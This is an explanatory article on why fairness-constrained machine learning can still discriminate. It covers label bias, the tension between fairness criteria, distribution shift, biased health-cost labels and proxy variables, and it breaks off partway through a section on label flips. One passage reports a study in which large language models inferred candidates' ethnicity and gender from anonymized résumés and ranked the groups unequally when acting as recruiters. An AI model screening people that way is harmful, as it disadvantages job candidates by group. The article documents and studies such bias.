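# Why fair learning can still discriminate: biased training data, distribution shift and proxy variables

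## How a model learns from past decisions and what fairness constraints require

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how automated decisions treat different groups of people, especially those protected by discrimination law. Much of it concerns machine learning, in which a computer derives a decision rule from records of past cases instead of following one written by a programmer. Lenders, employers and courts use such rules to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail. If the people who made the past decisions discriminated, a rule that fits their records well can continue to discriminate. Researchers have therefore proposed constraints on the learning, such as requiring that men and women be approved at the same rate. Whether a constraint undoes the discrimination depends a good deal on what is wrong with the records.

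### From old loans to a decision rule

A lender might have records of 10,000 past loans. Each record contains facts from the borrower's application (income, debts, years in the job, missed payments) and the loan's outcome. The facts are the *features*, $X$. The outcome is the *label*, $Y$, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The records may also include a *protected attribute*, $A$, a characteristic such as race or sex that the law or ethics forbids basing decisions on. *Supervised learning* is the search for a function $f$ that predicts a new applicant's label from their features, $\hat Y = f(X)$.

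The search needs a measure of how bad a wrong prediction is. This is the *loss*, $\ell(\hat y, y)$, and in the simplest case it is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a mistake. The learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside $f$ so as to bring down the average loss over the loans it learns from, which form the *training set*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Many methods first estimate the probability $r(x) = P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ that an applicant with features $x$ will repay, called a score, and then approve everyone above some threshold. The loss determines the best threshold. When both kinds of mistake cost the same, it is one half. Suppose instead that lending to a defaulter costs 82 and turning away a good borrower costs 18 in lost interest. For someone with repayment probability $r$, the expected cost is $82(1-r)$ for approving and $18r$ for refusing, so approval is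 cheaper only when $r$ exceeds 0.82.

This procedure works the same way however the labels were produced. A loan ends in an observable event, but hiring and university admissions often do not. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that developers in these areas typically train on past human evaluations, so an old hiring decision stands in for the applicant's quality. The model then learns to predict the evaluators' judgments. If the evaluators marked one group down, the labels contain *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded label and the fair or true one that disadvantages that group.

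A rule can do well on its training loans by memorizing them, so the lender sets aside, say, 2,000 of the 10,000 loans at random as a *held-out test set*, trains on the other 8,000, and measures the average loss on the test set. According to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, this average is an unbiased estimate of the loss on future cases, provided that the test items come from the distribution of interest. A *distribution* describes how common each combination of features, protected attribute and label is in a population. The usual assumption is that the training loans, the test loans and next year's applicants are all independent draws from one distribution. In *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) observe that fair-learning methods, too, have mostly been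 evaluated under this assumption, which they call strong and often broken in real deployments.

### Four outcomes and four criteria

A yes-or-no prediction can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways:

| | Model approves ($\hat Y = 1$) | Model refuses ($\hat Y = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Borrower repays ($Y = 1$)** | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| **Borrower defaults ($Y = 0$)** | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

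"Positive" means favorable here. Papers on loan default often call the default itself the positive class, which swaps the meanings of "false positive" and "false negative" and frequently causes confusion, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

In an invented example, the lender tries a model on 100 applicants from each of two groups and later learns whether each of the 200 would have repaid a loan.

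| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 45 | 30 |
| False negatives | 15 | 10 |
| False positives | 15 | 10 |
| True negatives | 25 | 50 |

Each group has 100 applicants, of whom 60 repay in group 1 and 40 in group 2. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' *base rates*. Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for judging whether a model is fair, and four of them matter most for what follows.

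*Demographic parity* holds when each group receives favorable predictions at the same rate:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=2)$$

The model approves 45 + 15 = 60 people in group 1 and 30 + 10 = 40 in group 2, so it fails by 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to this criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval percentages matched. It also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. In this example, a perfect predictor would approve exactly 60 people in group 1 and 40 in group 2.

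Hardt and his coauthors proposed looking first at the people who deserve approval. Under *equal opportunity*, people with a favorable label receive favorable predictions at the same rate in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, A=2)$$

Each side is a true positive rate, TP/(TP + FN). The rate is 45/60 in group 1 and 30/40 in group 2, which is 75% in both, so the model satisfies the constraint.

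*Equalized odds* requires the equation to hold for people with an unfavorable label ($Y=0$) as well as for those with a favorable one ($Y=1$). The false positive rate, FP/(FP + TN), must therefore also be equal across groups, but it is 15/40 = 37.5% in group 1 and 10/60 = 16.7% in group 2. The model fails this condition because a future defaulter from group 1 is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one from group 2.

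The last criterion starts from the prediction and looks at what it is worth. *Predictive parity* holds when an approval means the same thing in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=1) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat Y=1, A=2)$$

Each side is a positive predictive value (PPV), TP/(TP + FP). In group 1, 45 of the 60 approved applicants repay, and in group 2, 30 of the 40 do. The PPV is 75% in both groups, so the model passes.

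The same model passed two tests and failed two, and better engineering would not generally have prevented this. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when base rates differ, a classifier that makes mistakes cannot satisfy predictive parity and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. A score can correspond to the same probability in both groups, and also have the same average in both groups among people with the same label, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

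The reason is visible in an identity that Chouldechova used. With $p$ for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate,

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}$$

In the invented table, the second factor is 1/3 and the third is 3/4 for both groups. Only the first factor differs, at 1.5 for group 1 and 0.67 for group 2, so the false positive rates must also differ, at 37.5% for group 1 and 16.7% for group 2.

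Chouldechova's real-world example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida data she analyzed, which covered 6,150 defendants, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the two groups' error rates had to differ in some way wherever predictive parity held.

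All of the four criteria except demographic parity use the label $Y$, so anyone who applies those three relies on the labels being accurate. Barrainkua and her coauthors state that equal opportunity and equalized odds assume unbiased labels, and Hardt and his coauthors warned that the measurement of the target "might in itself be unreliable or biased."

### Imposing a constraint

A *fairness constraint* is a condition on the model that some such statistic be equal, or nearly equal, across groups. *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024), a survey, gives the general form of the training problem. In the notation used here it is

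$$\min_f \; E[\ell(f(X), Y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E[g(f(X), A)] \le \epsilon$$

where $g$ measures how strongly the predictions depend on the protected attribute and $\epsilon$ is the amount of dependence that the developer will tolerate. (Simply deleting the protected attribute from the file does not do the job, because other features can act as *proxies*, which carry information about it.)

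Developers can try to satisfy a fairness constraint before, during or after training. Before training, they can change some of the labels, give some records more weight than others, or re-encode the features so that they no longer reveal the protected attribute. During training, they can add the constraint to the optimization or add a penalty for unfairness to the loss. This can give the most accurate model for a given constraint, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code. After training, they can adjust the model's outputs, typically by setting a different approval threshold for each group. This works even if they can't inspect the model's internals, but a common objection is that it explicitly treats people differently by group.

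The 2016 paper by Hardt and his coauthors is the standard example of adjustment after training. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group, chosen so that the true positive rates match. Equalized odds also requires the false positive rates to match, which a single threshold per group usually cannot achieve. Hardt and his coauthors therefore use two thresholds in a group. Applicants above both get the loan, applicants below both do not, and a weighted coin toss decides for those in between.

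They tested this on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute and a lender who, as in the calculation above, profits only from applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. The benchmark was the profit from setting the best threshold separately for each racial group with no fairness constraint. A single race-blind threshold kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. The race-blind threshold cost the lender little, but Black applicants who would not have defaulted found it much harder to qualify than others did. Equalized odds cost more because it requires the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group whose behavior the scores predict worst.

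Figures like these are usually cited as evidence of a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) rejects that interpretation when the data are biased, because the apparent loss of accuracy under a fairness constraint is then a loss in how well the model reproduces biased records.

### When the data and the applicants differ

A *distribution shift* is any systematic difference between the data a model learns from and the data on which people evaluate or use it. Four kinds recur in the literature. In the table, "train" marks the training data and "new" marks later data.

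| Shift | What changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P_{\text{train}}(X) \ne P_{\text{new}}(X)$, while $P(Y \mid X, A)$ stays the same | A recession lowers applicants' incomes, but people with a given income and debt repay as often as before. |
| Base-rate shift | $P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid A) \ne P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid A)$, while $P(X \mid Y, A)$ stays the same | Defaults rise in group 2, but its repayers and its defaulters each look the same on paper as before. |
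| Concept shift | $P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X, A) \ne P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid X, A)$ | Rents rise, and people with the same income and debt default more often. |
| Demographic shift | $P_{\text{train}}(A) \ne P_{\text{new}}(A)$ | The lender opens branches in a new district, and group 2 grows from a tenth of applicants to a third. |

Names for these shifts vary. The table uses the definition of base-rate shift from *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026), in which each group's base rate can change by a different amount. Many authors call a change in the overall base rate "label shift," which is unrelated to label bias. According to Barrainkua and her coauthors, most real shifts combine more than one type.

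A held-out test set does not reveal any of these, or faults already in the data, because the lender drew it from the same 10,000 loans as the training set. In *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019) argue that a model trained on discriminatory decisions should be tested on non-discriminatory data. They treat the difference between the two datasets as a concept shift, meaning that the same features carry a different probability of the favorable label. The test set would consist of *fair data*, which the same process would have produced without discrimination, but such data are usually unavailable.

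The ordinary test can miss a difference between the groups in the invented table. Suppose the labels are loan officers' verdicts on who is creditworthy, with no repayment data to check them against, and the officers wrongly marked down 10 of the 50 people in group 2 whom the table counts as true negatives. Those 10 are really false negatives, so the true positive rate in group 2 is 30/50, or 60%, against 75% in group 1. But the lender tests the model against the officers' verdicts, so it computes 30/40 for group 2, finds 75% in both groups, and reports that equal opportunity holds. A bigger test set would not help, because the officers' errors would be just as common in it.

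Researchers can measure this effect in the rare datasets that have both true and biased labels. One such dataset records which students actually passed an exam. In 2023 Lenders and Calders asked people to guess from the students' features who would pass, after priming that biased their guesses against male students. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) compares a new bias-correction method with established ones on these data. The new method predicted the real exam results better, but scoring against the biased guesses made the established methods look more accurate.

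*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests the effect of deliberately corrupting training labels in image segmentation, where a model marks out the part of a picture that shows a given object. It compares the accuracy gap between groups measured on the corrupted labels with the gap measured on clean ones. When the corruption level rose from 50% to 75% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the gap measured on corrupted labels shrank from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the true gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The paper calls this the "biased ruler effect" and concludes that an intervention aimed at closing the measured gap could widen the true one.

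## Past discrimination as a gap between recorded data and fair data

Grabowicz and colleagues propose that a fair-learning method may train on any available records, but succeeds only if the resulting model predicts fair data well. Under this standard, past discrimination is the gap between the recorded data and the fair data, which researchers can measure if they have both datasets.

### Scoring a model on fair data

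Let $Y$ be the label in the records and $U$ the label that a non-discriminatory process would have given the same person. Both kinds can exist in one organization, since some members of a hiring team may discriminate while colleagues following nearly the same procedure do not. A *discriminatory concept shift* is the change from a process that produces $U$ to one that produces $Y$. For some combinations of features and group,

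$$P_{\text{recorded}}(Y=1 \mid X, A) \ne P_{\text{fair}}(U=1 \mid X, A)$$

An inequality like this can arise without discrimination, for example when rising rents lead to more defaults. Grabowicz and colleagues call the shift discriminatory only if discrimination produced it, and they define three forms of discrimination. In *direct discrimination*, the protected attribute influences the decision when the other variables are held fixed. In *indirect discrimination*, the decision relies on a variable whose link to the protected attribute is unfair. In *induced discrimination*, a variable associated with the protected attribute gets a different weight than it would in a fair process, because it acts as a proxy for that attribute. In their scheme, the law determines which influences are unfair.

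The running example is the interest rate on a loan. A fair clerk charges $u = \beta_0 - x$, a fixed starting rate minus an amount that grows with the applicant's salary. A discriminating clerk charges $y = \beta_0 - x + a$, where $a$ is positive for non-white applicants and negative for white ones. An ordinary learning method with access to race will learn the discriminating clerk's formula, and it will appear very accurate when tested on that clerk's other decisions.

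*Cross-loss* is the error of such a model on fair data. If $\hat y_m$ is the prediction of the model that method $m$ learned from the recorded data, then

$$\text{cross-loss}(m) = E[\ell(\hat y_m, U)]$$

Suppose the discriminating clerk adds one percentage point for non-white applicants and subtracts one for white applicants, and the two groups are equally large. Suppose also that every clerk's rates vary randomly around the formula with a variance of 0.25. In an ordinary test on the discriminating clerk's own records, the model's average squared error is then 0.25, the lowest possible. On fair data, the race term adds 1 to this error, so the cross-loss is 1.25.

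Since losses on different datasets have different scales, Grabowicz and colleagues also define *resilience*:

$$\Omega_m = \frac{E[\ell(\hat u, U)]}{E[\ell(\hat y_m, U)]}$$

Here $\hat u$ is the prediction of a model trained on fair data by ordinary learning, so the numerator is the error that remains even without discrimination in the training set. Resilience runs from 0 to 1. The model in the example scores 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and a method that recovered the fair clerk's formula from the tainted records would score 1.

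Developers often don't know whether their records contain discrimination, and the standard applies in both cases. A method that corrects for discrimination where there was none pulls its model away from the fair data, and its cross-loss rises. Satisfying a fairness constraint counts for nothing in itself. (The method that Grabowicz and his coauthors built to do well on this standard trains with the protected attribute and then removes its influence.)

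### Four faults in the records

The most familiar fault in recorded data is prejudiced labeling. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide, unfairly, that people from minorities have violated their parole. The recorded violations then reflect the officers' prejudice as well as the parolees' conduct.

A badly chosen outcome is harder to spot because every entry in the records can be accurate. A health system that wants to find the patients who need the most care may train a model to find those who will cost the most. Two equally sick people can cost very different amounts if one has trouble getting to a doctor.

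Records can also leave people out. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* describes the risk of training a screening tool on people with the best access to health care and then using it where access varies. Lenders' records have a similar gap because they don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

Finally, a feature can be less accurate for one group than for another. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, vary in accuracy across racial groups because of differences in skin characteristics, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. A model that interprets a reading the same way for everyone will misjudge some patients, even if every diagnosis in its training data was correct.

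These faults need different repairs. Grabowicz and colleagues designed their framework for tainted labels. They treat the underrepresentation of a group as a separate kind of shift, which developers can address by giving the group's records more weight. If those records have prejudiced labels, the extra weight does not correct the labels and increases their influence on the model.

### Health cost in place of health need

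The best-documented case of a badly chosen outcome comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial software to select patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to the inputs, predictions and training objective of one widely used product, together with data on the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

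The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to produce a risk score for the next year, and it did not use race as a feature. Patients above the 97th percentile of the score automatically qualified for the program. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at a given score. To estimate the effect on enrollment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected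 group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The gap comes from the label the developers trained the algorithm to predict, which was total medical spending. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to explain the lower spending, including transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' behavior.

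The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. The table shows what each model captured in the 3% of patients it ranked highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
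| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels look defensible by the usual measures of predictive quality, but the Black share of the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last. Doctors' discretion did little to compensate. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, and the difference was not statistically significant.

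The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to replace the label with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. This test used existing data, and the change had not yet been built into the product. It is still strong evidence that the original label was a source of the bias, because the features and training procedure stayed the same and no one imposed a fairness constraint.

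Later work suggests that developers do not always need a better label. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) kept cost as the label and changed the features. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had released, which imitates the original records to protect patients' privacy. They compared a model with 150 features, including past spending and demographics, with one that used only the 128 features describing current health. At every program size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

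The extra information made the larger model better at predicting cost but worse at predicting need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding a feature must have this effect if, once the other features are known, it is associated with more of one outcome and less of the other. In their example, if two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood, that person probably committed fewer offenses but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but worsens its predictions of crime.

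Developers may also be able to detect a biased label early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents AEquity, a diagnostic tool that compared the candidate labels in the health care data and identified the least biased one from a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

Spending is still a common prediction target. Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, pays private Medicare Advantage plans according to a formula that predicts each member's health spending from demographics and diagnoses. These payments total more than $450 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms*. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the formula's scores for Black and Hispanic members often lead to lower payments than their care requires, partly because of underdiagnosis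 and poor access to providers.

A fairness constraint cannot safely replace a good label. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined seven controversial health care algorithms and found that popular ways of making such algorithms fairer can leave patients of every racial and ethnic group worse off.

### From a fairness constraint to a fair model

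The hospital algorithm did not use race, and its scores corresponded to about the same cost in both groups. Its maker could have presented this as proof of fairness. The reasoning behind such a claim usually goes unstated, but it needs four premises:

- (a) The labels are what fair decisions would have been.
- (b) The people recorded represent the people to be judged.
- (c) The deployment population, meaning the people to whom the finished model is applied, resembles them.
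- (d) Equal group statistics mean that nobody is judged by group membership or a stand-in for it.

Therefore, a model that meets a fairness constraint on its training data is fair.

If premises (a), (b) and (c) hold, an equality found in the records also holds for the fair labels of the people the model will evaluate. If premise (d) also holds, we can use that equality between groups to draw a conclusion about how the model treats each person.

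Premise (a) failed at the hospital because the label was cost, while a fair decision would have followed need. Loftus and colleagues point out more generally that a model can satisfy equalized odds or calibration (the requirement that a prediction mean the same thing in each group) and still preserve bias that is already in the labels. The formula for demographic parity contains no label, but the model still learns from the labels whom to approve within each group, so a lender can approve equal shares of each group and still choose the wrong people.

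An accurate label may not be enough either. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, imagine employers who discriminate against people with disabilities, which makes it harder for those people to repay their loans. The repayment records are correct and the lender did nothing wrong. Whether (a) holds depends on whether a fair decision should make up for the employers' discrimination.

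Premise (b) concerns how people got into the records. If a lender used to turn away most applicants from one district, the few it accepted were probably unusual, so a true positive rate computed from them is of little use for judging other people in the district. Premise (c) concerns what happens later. Even a lender with complete and accurate records can open a branch in another city or face a recession. Better record-keeping would help with (b) but cannot guarantee (c).

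Premise (d) can be false even when the other premises are true. Suppose half of the applicants in group 1 earn more than $40,000 and half of those in group 2 earn more than $50,000. A lender that uses these figures as the groups' cut-offs approves half of each group, which satisfies demographic parity exactly. But an applicant who earns $45,000 gets the loan only if they are in group 1. Some people would defend separate cut-offs as compensation for an unjust income gap, though they would then have to accept that the lender judges people by group, and so reject (d).

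### When nobody can observe the fair data

An objection to judging models by cross-loss is that it requires the fair label $U$, and a lender that had fair labels would train on them. People who disagree about which past decisions were fair will also disagree about $U$.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, show how much depends on this disagreement. They distinguish the qualities a decision should be based on (the *construct space*) from the recorded measurements of those qualities (the *observed space*). For instance, a college may care about an applicant's grit but see only a questionnaire score. Nobody can inspect the construct space, so any guarantee of fairness requires assumptions about it.

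One possible assumption is that the records reflect reality, or "what you see is what you get." Let $d(p,q)$ be the true difference between applicants $p$ and $q$ in the respects that matter for the decision, and $\hat d$ the difference between their records. The assumption is that there is a mapping $f$ from people to records such that, for every pair and some small $\epsilon$,

$$|d(p,q) - \hat d(f(p), f(q))| \le \epsilon$$

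The rival assumption, "we're all equal," is that the groups are alike in their underlying traits. Formally, the *Wasserstein distance* between any two groups in the construct space is close to zero. This distance is the average amount one would have to move the members of one group to make their distribution match the other's.

Each assumption supports a different guarantee. If the records reflect reality, a rule that gives similar decisions to people with similar records also gives similar decisions to people who really are similar. If the groups do not really differ, a rule that gives them similar outcomes is non-discriminatory, even when the records are skewed. Either rule does harm when its assumption is false. For example, Friedler and colleagues point out that equalizing outcomes between groups that really differ discriminates against the better-performing one.

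A lending example shows the consequences for cross-loss. Loan officers rated 60 of 100 applicants in group 1 creditworthy and 40 of 100 in group 2. One model copies their verdicts. Another equalizes the approval rates by also approving the next 20 applicants in group 2. If the records reflect reality, the copying model makes no mistakes and the equalizing model wrongly approves 20 people, an error rate of 10%. If instead the groups are alike, the verdicts on group 1 were right, and the officers wrongly marked down those 20 people in group 2, then the equalizing model makes no mistakes and the copying model has the 10% error rate.

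Evidence can help decide whether to take recorded data at face value. Friedler and colleagues cite research in which the verbal questions of the SAT, an American college admission test, functioned differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. This does not establish that the groups are alike, because a skewed test can exaggerate a real difference as well as create a false one. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives a similar example from criminal justice, in which police may arrest members of one group more often for the same crime. Arrest records then misstate who reoffends, and the true rates are usually impossible to measure.

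Part of the disagreement is moral, so evidence alone cannot settle it. As Friedler and colleagues note, a college might accept that groups differ in achievement today and still decide to treat them as equal, on the grounds that the difference comes from schools and neighborhoods that the applicants did not choose. Researchers also disagree about whether similar individuals should receive similar treatment or groups should receive similar outcomes. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) traces this dispute to the same source, the two sides' different assumptions about the records.

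Researchers can still use cross-loss to test a method without knowing the fair data for every real case, by starting from labels that nobody has reason to dispute and adding the discrimination themselves. Grabowicz and colleagues did this with photographs labeled by hair color. They changed the labels of half the blond men in the training set to "not blond" and kept the true labels for testing. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also uses synthetic data to study types of bias one at a time. These tests are less informative when the simulation is less realistic, and a method that corrects for a simple, uniform prejudice may fail against a subtler one.

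Some real datasets contain both labels. The hospital records held cost and illness for the same patients, which allowed Obermeyer's team to measure the bias. Grabowicz and colleagues suggest collecting more such pairs by running experiments with human decision-makers or by using statistics to identify the fair members of a hiring team.

When researchers can't observe the true outcome, they can test how their results change under different assumptions about it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had arrest data on 25,918 felony cases but no record of who had actually reoffended. They simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions about how it relates to neighborhood, given a person's age and past arrests. Leaving out neighborhood improved predictions when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than otherwise similar people, and worsened predictions when those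 people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The simulations therefore identify what a court would need to know to choose between the models.

Developers cannot determine the strength of the bias from biased records alone. If they try to learn the bias and the classifier together from biased labels, many combinations fit the records equally well, and some include a biased classifier. *ProbLog4Fairness* instead estimates the strength of the bias from a small set of cases that have both a biased and a clean label, or takes it from expert knowledge.

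## How proxies carry discrimination when the protected attribute is withheld

A lender that suspects racial bias in its records may delete the race column and train a model on the rest. The model then cannot use race directly, but the learning algorithm will still fit the biased labels using the remaining features. Grabowicz and colleagues compare the result to redlining, in which American lenders denied loans to people in mostly minority neighborhoods.

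### What the model learns when race is missing

Their loan example shows how much of the discrimination survives. As before, the fair clerk charges $u = \beta_0 - x_1$, where $x_1$ is salary, and the discriminating clerk charges $y = u + a$, where $a$ is +1 for non-white applicants and −1 for white ones. If the groups are equally large, $a$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The records also contain a second feature, $x_2$, which describes the applicant's neighborhood. The fair clerk ignores it. Both features also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Salary is uncorrelated with race and with neighborhood, but neighborhood and race have a correlation of $r$.

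The lender deletes $a$ and fits the discriminating clerk's rates by least squares. Because the two features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the coefficient of each one is simply its covariance with $y$:

$$\text{cov}(x_1, y) = -1, \qquad \text{cov}(x_2, y) = \text{cov}(x_2, a) = r$$

The model is therefore

$$\hat y = \beta_0 - x_1 + r x_2$$

It gives neighborhood a weight of $r$, where a fair process would give it none. This is induced discrimination. The cross-loss, or error on fair data, is

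$$E[(\hat y - u)^2] = E[(r x_2)^2] = r^2$$

If the lender had kept race, the cross-loss would have been $E[a^2] = 1$. With a correlation of 0.8, deleting race lowers it only to 0.64. (These figures leave out the random variation of 0.25 in the clerks' rates. With it, the cross-loss falls from 1.25 to 0.89, and resilience rises from 0.20 to 0.28.)

A correlation of 0.8 could arise in a city with two equally large neighborhoods, where 90% of non-white applicants live in one and 90% of white applicants in the other. The model adds 0.8 percentage points to every rate in the first neighborhood and subtracts 0.8 in the second. On average, non-white applicants pay 0.64 points more than the fair rate, compared with 1 point under the discriminating clerk. White applicants in the first neighborhood also pay too much, although the clerk had given them a discount.

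An ordinary test, which compares the model's output with the discriminating clerk's own decisions, would mislead the lender. The model's error on this test is $1 - r^2$, or 0.36 here. A better proxy lowers this error and raises the cross-loss by the same amount, so a lender that chooses features by their accuracy on the records will prefer the ones that reveal race best.

### Many weak proxies

The same argument works for any number of features. Let $\hat a$ be the best linear prediction of race from all the features in the file. The model trained without race is then $\beta_0 - x_1 + \hat a$, and its cross-loss is the variance of $\hat a$. Since $a$ has a variance of 1, this is the share of the variation in race that the features jointly predict. The formula still holds when salary is correlated with race, but some of the racial penalty then goes into the weight on salary, a feature that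 the fair clerk also uses.

No single feature has to reveal much. Suppose $k$ features each have a correlation of $\rho$ with race and are unrelated to one another within each racial group. Together they predict this share of its variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{k\rho^2}{1 + (k-1)\rho^2}$$

If each feature has a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ with the protected attribute, one feature predicts 4% of the attribute's variance, ten predict 29% and a hundred predict 81%. Real features overlap, so predicting as much usually takes more of them, but consumer databases have plenty. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single revealing features such as a ZIP code or surname, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that reveal the attribute together. A reviewer who checks features one at a time can miss a complex proxy.

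Grabowicz and colleagues simulated yes-or-no decisions and found, as expected, that models trained on discriminatory labels without the protected attribute had lower resilience when a legitimate feature was more strongly correlated with that attribute. In their experiment with relabeled photographs of blond men, they also trained an image network without gender information. The network instead used visual cues such as hair and face shape, and predicted the true labels poorly, especially for blond men.

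Text can reveal protected attributes just as well. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 large language models on résumés without names. The researchers wrote 100 résumés for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women, without changing the qualifications. The models guessed the candidates' ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997, and their gender with scores between 0.911 and 0.980. F1 combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

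One strong proxy was enough for ethnicity. With the list of languages alone, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97. Gender took several weaker ones:

| Information added to the résumé | F1 for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies | 0.98 |

When the models acted as recruiters, they also treated the groups differently. In one test, each model chose between a résumé with the added details and the same résumé without them. The win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Chinese men ranked first most often, and Indian candidates did worst. In a second test, where the models scored résumés for a shortlist, Malay women came last. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably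 help.

These results do not establish that the models first inferred a candidate's group and then penalized it, because a recruiter might also treat a robotics club as evidence of ability. Tan and colleagues respond that the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. In another test, the résumés differed only in the stated language, and the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models, although none of the jobs required a language. However, the details were deliberately stereotypical, and human readers also guessed ethnicity perfectly once they had seen all of them. The study measures how models respond to obvious cues, and Tan and colleagues say that it does not estimate discrimination in real hiring.

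*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models. Gender remained easy to recover after the researchers anonymized the text and made its wording gender-neutral, but the résumés contained little trace of ethnicity.

### Label flips in seven datasets

If proxies carry discrimination from the labels into the model, biased labels should harm a group more when the features reveal who belongs to it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* on seven datasets, five of tabular records and two of medical images. They used one tabular dataset, Adult, twice, with sex and then marital status as the protected attribute.

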